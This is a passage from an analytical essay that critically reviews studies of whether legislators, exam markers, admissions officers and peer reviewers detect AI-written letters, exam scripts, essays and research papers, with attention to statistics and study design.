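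### Letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner describe their experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each. For each side of each issue, the researchers gave GPT-3 one of these letters and had it write 100 new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, or four or five each. About half were human-written. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so conscientious and negligent offices should have received much the same mix.

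*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. The difference of 1.9 percentage points was statistically significant. With half the emails in each group and emails treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 to 2.7 points. The AI-written emails got 11% fewer replies, or about 300 fewer in all.

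The results varied by issue. On gun control and health care, the two rates were almost identical. On education, the AI letters did slightly better, but not significantly. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they did worse by about four points. Kreps and Kriner conclude that on the first three issues, GPT-3's letters were almost indistinguishable from human ones to legislators' offices. But if the emails were spread evenly, each issue had only about 2,700 in each group, which leaves a margin of error of about two points either way, so a gap as large as the overall one could easily go undetected.

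### Why the human-written letters matter

The human-written letters in Kreps and Kriner's experiment show how often an office replies when no machine is involved, so only the difference between the groups needs explaining. If the experiment had sent only AI letters, about 85% would have gone unanswered, but this would not show that legislators saw through them, because legislators ignore most letters from people too. Nor would the 2,500 replies show that legislators were fooled 2,500 times.

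A count of undetected texts has no human-written baseline, so it can't separate readers who were fooled from readers who weren't paying attention. In an experiment with a human-written control arm, inattention affects both groups. The Zurich experiment on Reddit had a human comparison for how persuasive the comments were, but not for how often readers suspected they were AI-written. Weiss's survey had a human comparison for suspicion, which revealed how often people mistook human-written comments for machine-written ones, but his test of the agency did not.

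An important weakness of the control arm is that the students were only posing as constituents. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, some legislators told the researchers afterwards that they had ignored emails from people who didn't identify themselves as local or whose names they didn't know. That habit would have reduced replies to both groups. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 did almost as well as politically engaged students at impersonating constituents, but not how either compares with real constituents. If real constituents get answers 40% of the time, for example, then legislators were recognizing many of both groups' emails as fake.

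Other accounts of the study claim more than the data support. Kreps (2023), in *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, a talk for the president's science advisers, lists among the study's findings that people "cannot discern the difference" across all types of text. A study plan published by the Social Science Research Council cites the experiment as showing that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" between AI-written and human-written text. Taken literally, the claim that people cannot discern the difference is hard to reconcile with a statistically significant gap in replies. But the gap doesn't measure whether legislators recognized AI-written text, since they may have just found some of GPT-3's letters duller.

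### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. They borrowed the method of comparing reply rates from studies of discrimination, in which researchers email officials under, for example, Hispanic or Muslim names. The method suits those studies better because a constituent who gets no answer has been treated worse, whatever the official was thinking. Kreps and Kriner had to infer from the replies what legislators believed about who wrote the letters.

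The 11% shortfall in replies would mean that offices recognised 11% of the AI-written emails if they ignored every one they recognised and treated the rest like human ones. But they may have recognised more and replied anyway. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that one office wrote back to query an AI-written email in which a writer called Rebecca Johnson claimed to be a single father. Although that reply expressed suspicion, the data would count it as a success for the AI-written email.

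An office can politely answer a bad letter or ignore a good one without anyone judging its argument, and the legislator may see neither letter. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), including Kreps, asked 120 people to play legislators' staff and answer constituents' emails using a language model's suggestions. An office that worked this way might not read a letter closely enough to evaluate it.

The legislators said afterwards that they had judged the letters by looking for place names and local ways of speaking. One, from a poorer district, said that his constituents "write like they talk", so he had taken the more formal letters for spam or mail from outside the district. These checks partly tested whether the writer was a constituent, and they were good for a legislator's purposes. They work less well in a large district, and a sender who knew about them could ask the model for local detail.

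It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether a person or a machine wrote a letter. Kreps and Kriner print the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. A former congressman, alarmed that officials can't tell human letters from AI-written ones, wrote an article in The New Republic that prints the same openings with the labels swapped. The swap was presumably an editing mistake, but few readers could have caught it.

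### Flooding and counting

Kreps and Kriner mainly take their result as a warning that somebody could flood officials with fake opinion. This had already happened with cruder tools. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule against internet providers favouring some websites. Weiss reports that search-and-replace programs had produced 96% of them. Cornell's press release wrongly attributes the flood to language models. A sentence with eight slots and three interchangeable phrases for each has 3^8 = 6,561 versions, but they are obviously related once somebody compares them. A language model can write a million comments with no shared template. Weiss put the cost of his own operation, excluding the survey, at under $100.

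Febrizio (2023), writing soon after ChatGPT's release, argued that existing safeguards made ChatGPT unlikely to cause new problems for federal consultations. Regulations.gov, the website most agencies use, already had technology to check that a commenter was human. Weiss himself had recommended such checks, but admitted that people find ways round them.

The results could also be explained by officials often counting letters without assessing them. The former congressman recalls that his staff's briefing before a vote usually included a tally of emails and calls. If staff only want to know how many people support or oppose a bill, they have no reason to study the prose, and fluent fakes will go unnoticed. In that case, the mistake is counting each letter as one constituent.

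People could once inflate the comment count on a federal proposal with very little writing. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the public total. They tried it on one consultation, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a different proposal, about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the field for this number from the form in September 2026.

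Federal agencies aren't supposed to decide by the number of comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments and is more concerned with the substance of distinct arguments. An agency that follows this need not worry much about who wrote a comment that makes a legal or technical point. A thousand copies of a good argument should count for no more than one, although someone still has to find the argument among them. Legislators, however, can legitimately consider how many constituents care about something, so they need to know that the senders exist. Kriner suggests relying more on polls and town meetings.

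The volume of messages and officials' tendency to count them are probably both part of the explanation. Sending a flood of messages works best on officials who count them, so its success is poor evidence of how well those officials judge arguments.

### AI-assisted comments in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing to officials. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the volume made staff suspicious, because an agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments. The agency's security team contacted a small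 sample of senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

Three out of five is alarming, but even if those five were typical, a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised. The headline is also too confident. The newspaper could not establish how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people. Insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but dozens of local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Sierra Club, which supported the rules, describes a similar Bay Area campaign in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In that case, the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least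 ten emails had gone out under people's names without their consent.

The staff in Los Angeles asked whether the named senders had sent the emails, and didn't need to decide whether a machine had written them. The first question matters more, and the senders could answer it. The vote went ahead despite the staff's suspicion, so a covert test that counted only official rejections would have recorded no detection.

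The total number of comments can't show how much AI text agencies now receive. Marcum and Paine find that published comments on federal rules averaged 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. But the annual average had already grown sixfold between the early 2000s and 2008–2015, before language models could write a passable comment. A few consultations with organised campaigns also account for much of the volume.

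Official guidance mostly concerns labelling. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, acknowledged in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that agencies may struggle to tell computer-generated comments from human ones. It recommended flagging those they identify and took no position on how much weight to give the number of comments. In May 2024, the House passed a bill from the House Oversight Committee (2024) that would require every agency to set a policy on computer-generated comments. The Conference is now looking at the subject again, and in October 2026 it asked for views on how agencies process comments.

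A rule that treated all AI-written comments as suspect would cast doubt on useful ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are at a disadvantage under the present system, and that AI could help them put what they know in terms an agency has to address. If a nurse used a chatbot this way, her comment would be AI-written but contain real testimony, making it more useful to an agency than a form letter she had copied out by hand.

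Agencies have also begun to use AI to read the comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is analysing comments with a generative AI tool, and that former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with such help. A summary may leave out an argument that the agency was obliged to answer, and an official who reads only the summary has no way to notice. One person quoted by Erickson (2026), in slides on the use of AI in science and management, avoids this by using AI only as an index to comment letters and then reading the letters it points to.

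## AI exam answers at Reading and AI essays in admissions

Exam markers have less excuse than a legislator's office for not reading carefully, because the university pays them to read every script. They also grade each one, so the experiment at the University of Reading measured both whether markers reported AI-written work and how good they thought it was. The markers reported very little of it and graded it highly. Admissions staff at an American master's programme seem to have done almost the reverse. Nobody there was checking for AI, but applicants who used it were less likely to get in.

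### The Reading experiment

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to exams in five modules of Reading's psychology degree, from the first year to the last. Students took these exams at home, where they could use their notes and the internet, and could cheat by using ChatGPT. The researchers submitted 63 scripts through 33 fake student accounts. These scripts made up about 5% of the total in each module. Marking was anonymous, so the fake students looked like any other candidates.

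Three of the exams asked for four answers of up to 200 words each in two and a half hours. The other two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-line instruction to cite academic literature but leave out a reference list. They asked for 160 words to get 200, and for 2,000 to get about 1,500. When an essay stopped short, they told the model to continue, then joined the pieces without smoothing the transitions. They deleted stray reference lists and formatted the essays, but did not otherwise edit the text or discard any answers.

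The university's ethics lead classed the project as quality assurance, so it needed neither a research ethics review nor the markers' consent. The researchers report that the markers were very supportive when they found out. However, their head of school chaired the sessions where they found out, which may have discouraged complaints.

The markers were unaware of the experiment but knew about ChatGPT, which was in the news daily and had come up in staff meetings. Their misconduct guidance was to look out for answers that seemed too good for a timed exam, material from outside the module, and references that did not support the claims. Scarfe and colleagues point out that these are also common features of AI text. The marking software had no AI detector.

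### What the markers flagged

| Module | Exam | Student scripts | AI scripts | Flagged | Flags that mentioned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Year 2, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3, module 1 | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
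| Total | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 | 2 |

The well-known figure of 94% undetected is 59 scripts out of 63. The other four were flagged, but two of those flags did not mention AI. If those two are not counted as detections, 97% went undetected.

If the scripts were independent, the true flagging rate could be from about 2% to 15%. The real uncertainty is larger because one model wrote every script from two standard prompts, and the same markers read many of them.

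All four flags were on short-answer exams, but this is weak evidence that AI essays are harder to spot. Even if markers were equally likely to flag essays and short-answer exams, all four flags would be on short-answer exams about 27% of the time. Markers flagged none of the 17 essays, but the true flag rate for essays could still be as high as 16%.

Scarfe and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate, which is a more serious gap. If the markers flagged 72 of the 1,134 student scripts, they were no more likely to flag an AI script than a student's. Flagging four AI scripts would be quite impressive if they flagged no student scripts.

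The student scripts are also an uncertain comparison, because some students probably used ChatGPT too. Scarfe and colleagues think its use was widespread, citing the University of Glasgow, which logged over 150,000 connections to ChatGPT between May and August 2023. If many student scripts read like GPT-4, the planted ones would not have stood out, and a marker who reported every script that sounded like a chatbot might have had to report much of the class.

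At least some markers became suspicious and investigated. They told the researchers afterwards about answers that seemed too good to be true or cited references that did not seem to exist. Some had put the exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with a suspicious script, or had run the script through an online detector. The paper does not count these cases or give the number that were reported, so it is unknown how many suspicions went unreported.

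Scarfe and colleagues argue that their 6% detection rate probably overstates how often markers would catch real cheats, who would edit the text. That seems right for careful cheats. In the University of Reading's press release *AI generated exam answers undetected in real world test* (2024), the two lead researchers call the findings a "wakeup call" for educators. This is a fair warning about unsupervised exams, since these scripts would still have passed even if markers had privately suspected many more of them.

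### What a marker could do with a suspicion

The University of Reading's rules gave markers few ways to act on a mild suspicion. Under its 2019 staff guide, *ELECTRONIC SUBMISSION FEEDBACK AND GRADING*, a marker who suspects misconduct in coursework leaves the original mark in place, without a penalty, while others consider the case. An administrator enters a holding grade on the student's record. The school's director of teaching and learning then decides the case or refers it to a committee of the university senate.

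Such a report is serious because the committee can expel a student, according to the University of Reading's *Academic misconduct* page. The page treats take-home exams as coursework and normally counts misuse of AI as plagiarism. It dates from September 2023, after the experiment's exams, so the rules that summer may have differed in detail, and they were certainly less specific about AI. The university was still preparing its AI guidance for teachers in mid-September, according to its *AI guidance being developed for teaching staff* (2023). During the exams, AI fell under the general rule that work must be the student's own.

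A marker who suspected that a script was AI-written could therefore either start a disciplinary case or mark it like any other. The marker could deduct marks for faults in the work, such as a reference that did not support its claim, but the procedure did not allow deductions for sounding like ChatGPT. Anonymous marking also made it hard to gather more evidence, because the marker could not compare the script with the same student's earlier work. In their acknowledgements, Scarfe and colleagues ask readers which parts of the paper GPT-4 wrote, and how they would prove it if the researchers denied it. A marker who thought a script was 60% likely to be AI-written would have faced the same problem, and could reasonably have let it go.

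### How the AI scripts compared with the students'

British universities group marks into degree classes, including an upper second (60 to 69) and a first (70 and above). Scarfe and colleagues compared the median grade of the AI scripts in each module with the students' median. The AI scripts did better in four of the five modules, and their average advantage was just over half a class, or a little more than five points. In one first-year module it was nearly a full class. In the third-year module the AI scripts came towards the bottom of the students' range.

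The published grade plots leave out the four flagged scripts. This is sensible for measuring what students gain from undetected cheating, and four scripts could not have changed the medians much.

The study also reports an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts would outperform students, a figure based on group medians rather than individual scripts. For each module, the researchers drew a random group of student scripts, as many as there were AI scripts, checked whether the AI scripts had the higher median, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI scripts had the higher median almost every time in four modules, and 19% of the time in the third-year module. The overall figure matches a simple average of the five modules, (4 × 99.5 + 19) / 5 = 83.4, so the module with three AI scripts seems to count as much as the ones with 16.

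The 83.4% compares the medians of groups of scripts, so it is not the chance that an AI script beats a student's script. Comparing medians turns a moderate advantage into a near-certain win. Suppose 30% of students in a module scored above the AI median. The median of a random group of 15 students would then be above it only about 5% of the time.

A simpler and more useful figure from the same paper is that 16% of student scripts across the modules got a higher grade than the AI median for their module. The other 84% include ties, which are common because Reading's markers choose from a fixed list of grades, such as 62, 65 and 68.

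### Whether the high grades were mistakes

A high grade for an AI script may have been a correct judgement of the text, even though it credited a student with work that no student did. In the short-answer exams, students had under 40 minutes for each answer, while GPT-4 could already draw on a great deal of undergraduate psychology. Its answers may well have been better than most of theirs, and a marker who gave such an answer 72 was applying the marking criteria properly.

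The third-year module fits this explanation. Markers gave the AI essays lower grades there, and Scarfe and colleagues suggest this was because the essay demanded more abstract reasoning, which GPT-4 handled less well. If the markers had been rewarding fluent prose alone, the AI essays should have done well there too. But this evidence comes from three scripts, and the researchers are wary of reading much into them.

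Another possibility is that the markers overlooked errors in confident, tidy answers. The study cannot rule this out because it reports no independent check of the scripts for errors. Such a check could have started by looking up every citation in the 59 unflagged scripts and comparing the results with the grades. GPT-4 in 2023 sometimes invented references, the prompts asked for them, and markers were instructed to check whether they supported the claims. If scripts full of invented sources had received firsts, the markers would have failed to detect errors. The exam format made such failures more likely because candidates did not have to provide a reference list, which left markers with only a name and a date to check.

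The grades probably reflect answers that were good by the standards of these exams but contained an unknown number of errors that nobody caught. They do not show that the markers judged quality badly, but they are not strong evidence that the markers judged it well, because marks for written work can be much less reliable than they look.

### Equal marks for physics essays at Durham

Physicists at Durham University have tested how AI-written essays score in a module on the history and philosophy of physics, in which students write five 300-word essays. *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten AI submissions averaged 71, the same as the module's average. *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger comparison.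 Five markers who had worked on the module each graded the same 60 submissions, 30 by students and 30 by GPT-4, without knowing which were which. All the student work dated from before ChatGPT, so this comparison is much cleaner than Reading's.

The most recent account of these marks is in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tests AI systems as markers. It reports average human marks of 66.2 for the students' essays and 66.4 for the AI essays, a difference well within chance. The similar averages could suggest that the essays were equally good.

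The five markers in the same paper hardly agreed about which submissions were better. This is a strong reason not to treat equal average grades as evidence that GPT-4's work was as good as the students'. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a typical submission, two markers differed by almost seven marks. A marker who gave every submission a random grade around 66, without judging its quality, would also give the students and GPT-4 about equal averages.

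In the 2026 paper, researchers showed the AI markers five sample submissions with their grades. The average of the AI systems' marks then came within about three marks of the average human grade, closer than the human markers came to each other. But the AI ranking of the submissions had almost no relation to the human one. The systems had learned roughly what grade an essay typically gets, which is enough to match an average.

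Because agreement was low, the equal averages cannot show that the Durham markers weighed the AI essays carefully and found them as good as the students'. Low agreement does not prove that the markers were incompetent, because even good markers would order the submissions differently if the quality really was similar.

The averages may not be equal. Yeadon and colleagues reported in 2024, using the same set of marks, that the students averaged 66.9 and GPT-4 65.7. The 2026 analysis left out five submissions that served as samples, but this could have moved each average by only about 0.2 points, so the reversal remains unexplained. The 2024 paper reported that the gap was statistically insignificant (p = 0.107), but its test pooled lenient and harsh markers, whose averages ranged from about 62 to 73, and this variation made a gap between the students and GPT-4 harder to detect. All five markers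 gave the students slightly higher grades on average. Comparing only essays graded by the same marker gives a gap of 1.1 points with a standard error of about 0.56, just past the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.04). The gap is tiny either way, and an essay's grade depended far more on who marked it than on whether a student or GPT-4 wrote it.

The Reading grades are harder to attribute to random marking, which pulls the averages of two groups together and cannot put GPT-4 half a class ahead in four modules. The markers must have been responding to something in the scripts, whether better content or better polish. They had graded a few sample scripts together beforehand to agree on standards, which may have made them more consistent than the Durham markers.

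### AI essays in master's applications

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. The applicants supplied the AI text themselves, whereas researchers planted it in Reading's experiment. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and from 2023 applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

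Many applicants signed it anyway. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. By this measure, the share of applicants who submitted at least one AI-written essay was 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. Before ChatGPT, it was between 0.5% and 1.4% a year, which is a good estimate of how often the detector wrongly flags an applicant. The number of AI-written essays it misses is unknown.

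ChatGPT seems to have improved the essays. The researchers scored them with an automated system that they had calibrated against the judgement of admissions staff. Scores for grammar, style and clarity rose substantially after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. Scores for substance rose less, and some of those trends had begun before the release.

The admissions office did not screen essays with detection software or systematically look for violations. Even so, applicants who used AI did worse than similar applicants who did not. If nobody had noticed the AI essays, applicants who used AI should have done at least as well, given the extra polish.

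### How the adjusted estimates work

In 2023 and 2024, each additional AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of this gap reflects other differences between applicants who used AI and those who didn't, rather than how readers react to AI. To account for these differences, Isley and colleagues used double machine learning to compare applicants with similar files.

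Let *D* be the number of an applicant's essays that GPTZero classed as AI-written, *X* the measures of the rest of the application, and *Y* the decision, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. The model is

*Y* = *θD* + *g*(*X*) + error,

where *θ* is the effect of one AI essay and *g* can take almost any shape. The researchers train one model to predict *Y* from *X* and another to predict *D* from *X*. They subtract each prediction from the true value, leaving the part of the decision and the part of the AI use that the file does not explain. The slope of the first remainder on the second is the estimate of *θ*. An applicant who used more AI than the file would suggest, and was rejected despite a strong file, makes the estimate more negative. Each model makes predictions only for applicants it did not learn from, so it cannot simply memorise their results.

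| Adjusted for | Change in chance of admission per AI essay | 95% interval | Change for the average AI user (2.32 essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.7 points | −9.1 to −6.3 | −17.9 points |
| Rest of the application | −1.5 points | −2.7 to −0.3 | −3.5 points |
| Rest of the application and essay quality | −2.6 points | −3.8 to −1.4 | −6.0 points |

For example, if the programme would otherwise have admitted 20% of the applicants who used AI, it would have admitted 16.5% of them under the middle estimate.

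The middle row shows the total effect of AI use, including any benefit from better writing. The estimate adjusts for about 400 measures of grades, test scores, work history, recommendations and previous universities, which the researchers extracted from everything the admissions officers could see. This is a strength because a difference between applicants that the measures missed can bias the result only if it appeared somewhere in the file.

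Even so, adjusting for the file may have missed something. It removed about four fifths of the original gap, and slightly better measures might have removed more. A language model produced many of the measures, and no score fully captures whether a career makes sense or a recommendation is lukewarm. The lower end of the interval, 0.3 points per essay, is also close to zero. The estimate for 2023 alone is not statistically significant, though it is almost the same size as the 2024 estimate.

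The bottom row compares essays of equal quality to try to isolate the penalty for using AI. Isley and colleagues warn that this adjustment can introduce bias, because AI use affects quality. Suppose an applicant with little to say uses ChatGPT to raise an essay's score from 3 to 4. The adjustment compares this applicant with people who earned a 4 unaided and may have had better ideas. If officers can see that the ideas are thin, they will prefer the unaided applicants even if they never think about AI, and that preference will be included in the estimated AI penalty.

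The penalty also appears when the researchers use a second detector, Pangram, which gives estimates of 1.6 and 2.2 points, and when they compare applicants with any AI essay to those with none. But all the data come from one programme that banned AI, and these checks can't rule out that an unmeasured difference between the applicants explains the penalty.

### What the admissions officers noticed

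Isley and colleagues tested whether readers could have recognised the AI essays by giving five admissions officers 100 real essays from 2023 and 2024, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The essays answered the same question and came from applicants with similar profiles. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales. One officer stopped after 60 essays.

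The officers' AUC was 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.75, so they were clearly better than chance but made many mistakes. About 68% of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale were AI-written, and about 70% of those on the human side were human. One officer rated almost every essay "moderately likely human". Isley and colleagues can't tell whether this officer was unable to spot AI or unwilling to label essays as AI-written.

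The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. After adjustment for the automated quality score, the applicant's background and whether AI had in fact written the essay, each step up the AI scale went with a drop of about 0.11 points in quality, or about half a point out of six between "very likely human" and "very likely AI". After adjustment for suspicion, AI authorship had no detectable effect on the ratings. This suggests that the officers penalised essays that seemed AI-written, including those written by humans.

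A low opinion of an essay could also have led officers to suspect AI, since one who finds an essay bland may conclude that a machine wrote it. The automated score should account for some of this effect, but it measures quality imperfectly. The officers gave both ratings right after reading each essay, so the experiment cannot show which judgment came first.

It was also a prompted test. The researchers recruited staff who were about to review the next cycle's applications, so the five may not have made the decisions in 2023 and 2024. By the time of the test, they may have had more practice at recognising AI text than the people who made those decisions.

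### A penalty without a report

The two parts of the study are fairly consistent. Officers can often recognise AI essays and rate the ones they suspect lower, and applicants with AI essays were admitted less often than their files would predict. Most likely, some readers noticed the AI writing and marked it down without saying so. They may instead have disliked its generic content without considering who wrote it. A test that counted accusations would have missed either response.

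If an experimenter had planted AI essays in this admissions office and counted how many the staff reported, the count might well have been zero, because the office had no procedure for looking into violations. The experimenter could then have announced that AI essays were undetectable, even though the admission decisions would have contradicted that conclusion.

Admissions officers can act on a suspicion without reporting it because their decisions combine many impressions. An officer who is 60% sure that an essay is AI-written can be a little less enthusiastic about the applicant. The Reading markers were not supposed to do the same, because under the procedure they had to leave the mark unchanged. They gave the AI scripts high grades, so they probably weren't secretly taking many marks off. They may still have had suspicions they didn't report, since a marker who suspected a good script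 and followed the rules would have given it a good mark.

A silent penalty is worse than a formal accusation in one important respect, because the applicant never finds out and cannot respond. A Reading student under suspicion gets a hearing. Many of the applicants penalised may also be innocent. The officers' results imply that they suspected about 71% of AI essays and 33% of human ones. In 2024 GPTZero classed about 22% of all essays as AI-written, and at that rate roughly three in five of the essays the officers suspected would be human. After seeing the early results, the master's programme overhauled its admissions process for the 2025 cycle, and the researchers left that year's decisions out of their analysis.

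## AI-generated papers sent to conferences and journals

A reviewer for a scientific conference has to explain in writing what is wrong with a paper, whereas an admissions officer can mark an essay down without saying why, and an exam marker can give a grade without listing every mistake. If someone else then checks the same paper thoroughly, comparing the two lists of faults shows what the reviewers missed.

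The AI Scientist is a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford. In a 2025 test, the team submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop. Reviewers scored one of them highly enough for acceptance, but they missed most of the faults that the team found in it.

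### How the system wrote a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system, which combines existing language models, each with its own job. One model proposes research ideas, searches a database of published papers, and discards any idea that looks too much like existing work.

The system then writes code for the experiments and runs it. If a script crashes, the system marks it as buggy and may try to repair it later. If the script works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the plots for problems such as missing labels. Another model picks the most promising scripts to develop further, so the experiments branch out like a tree. The experiments go through four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and changing or removing parts of the method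 to see which ones matter. The best script from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

Finally, a model writes the paper in the conference's format, looks up literature to cite, and revises the draft several times. A paper takes from a few hours to about 15. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, who helped lead the project, puts the cost at around $140.

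### How people chose the three papers

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine learning conferences. The workshop collects negative results, meaning ideas that should have worked but didn't.

Yamada, Lange, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI Scientist-v2* how they chose the papers they submitted. They gave the system the workshop's theme and got about 20 ideas. They then changed the prompt to encourage practical applications, such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. They picked three of these ideas, ran the whole process several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

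The team's accounts of how it chose the manuscripts differ slightly. The Nature paper lists three criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was correct. The earlier technical report mentions a careful inspection for "overall coherence and scientific quality". According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team submitted what it thought were the top three. In all three accounts, experts screened the papers before the reviewers saw them.

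This filtering made the test much easier to pass, because reviewers who received all the manuscripts would have had to separate the good ones from the bad ones themselves. Lu and colleagues correctly note that without the filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others, but they conclude from this that it only saved money. The filtering resembles Weiss's choice of the most coherent GPT-2 comments, except that the people choosing here were experts in the subject.

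The technical report also doesn't give the number of runs per idea, so readers can't work out what share of the system's output was worth submitting. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through peer review, and left how often it could do so for later.

### What the reviewers knew and decided

The three papers were among the 43 that the workshop reviewed. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them opt out of reviewing such papers. The experiment therefore falls between a covert test and a prompted one, since reviewers knew they might be reading AI text but did not have to identify it.

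Lu and colleagues call the experiment a version of an "AI scientist Turing test", but the judge in Turing's test has to say which participant is the machine. The workshop reviewers judged the research, and their scores don't show whether they suspected that a paper was AI-generated. Three of the 43 papers were, so a reviewer with no other information should have thought any given paper 93% likely to be human-written.

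One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and within the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers, one on noisy labels in training data and one on detecting crop pests, scored below the threshold.

The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that did well, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had settled on rules for AI-generated science. It withdrew the successful paper before the organisers made a final decision. The organisers told the team they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it, so it is a small exaggeration to say that the paper "passed peer review".

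The choice of workshop probably helped. The successful paper tested a way of helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as unfamiliar arithmetic expressions, and reported that it didn't work. At most venues this would have counted heavily against the paper, but one of the workshop's reviewers praised it as a great example of the challenges such approaches face. Sakana AI defends the choice by arguing that science needs more places to publish negative results. That is fair, but the choice also meant that the system could succeed without an idea that worked.

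### What one acceptance in three shows

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If an ordinary researcher had submitted three papers, each with an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would have been accepted about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

The table compares three typical papers with three weaker ones that each have a one-in-three chance.

| Papers accepted | If each has a 70% chance | If each has a 33% chance |
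|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 30% |
| One | 19% | 44% |
| Two | 44% | 22% |
| Three | 34% | 4% |

The result doesn't show that the AI papers were worse than typical ones, because three typical papers would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. It is slight evidence that they were worse, since exactly one acceptance is about 2.3 times as likely with the weaker papers. With only three papers, the 95% interval for the system's true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%, even ignoring the filtering.

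Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the same point to Scientific American, saying that a mediocre graduate student would surely get one paper in three accepted at a place that accepts 70% of submissions.

The paper's rank gives a little more information than the decision. The best of the three AI papers scored higher than about 55% of submissions. The best of three typical papers would, on average, score higher than 75%, though it would do no better than the AI paper about 17% of the time (0.55³). This again suggests that the AI papers were somewhat below the workshop's average, but it is far from proof.

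Still, a 70% acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are lenient. It may be high because researchers seldom send nonsense to a specialist workshop. If the reviewers would accept an incoherent paper only 5% of the time, the chance that they would accept at least one of three such papers would be only 14%, and the AI Scientist's success would be decent evidence that it could write a coherent paper. Finding out how lenient reviewers are requires sending them papers with known faults, as researchers were doing long before language models.

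A stricter venue wouldn't have solved the problem by itself. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference. But that conference accepted 32% of papers in 2025, and at that rate three typical papers would have a 69% chance of at least one acceptance. Anyone who announces an accepted AI paper should say how many others they submitted and how many they discarded beforehand.

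The result is also old for the field. The version of the system described in the technical report wrote its code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so its two failures are weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

### The faults in the successful paper

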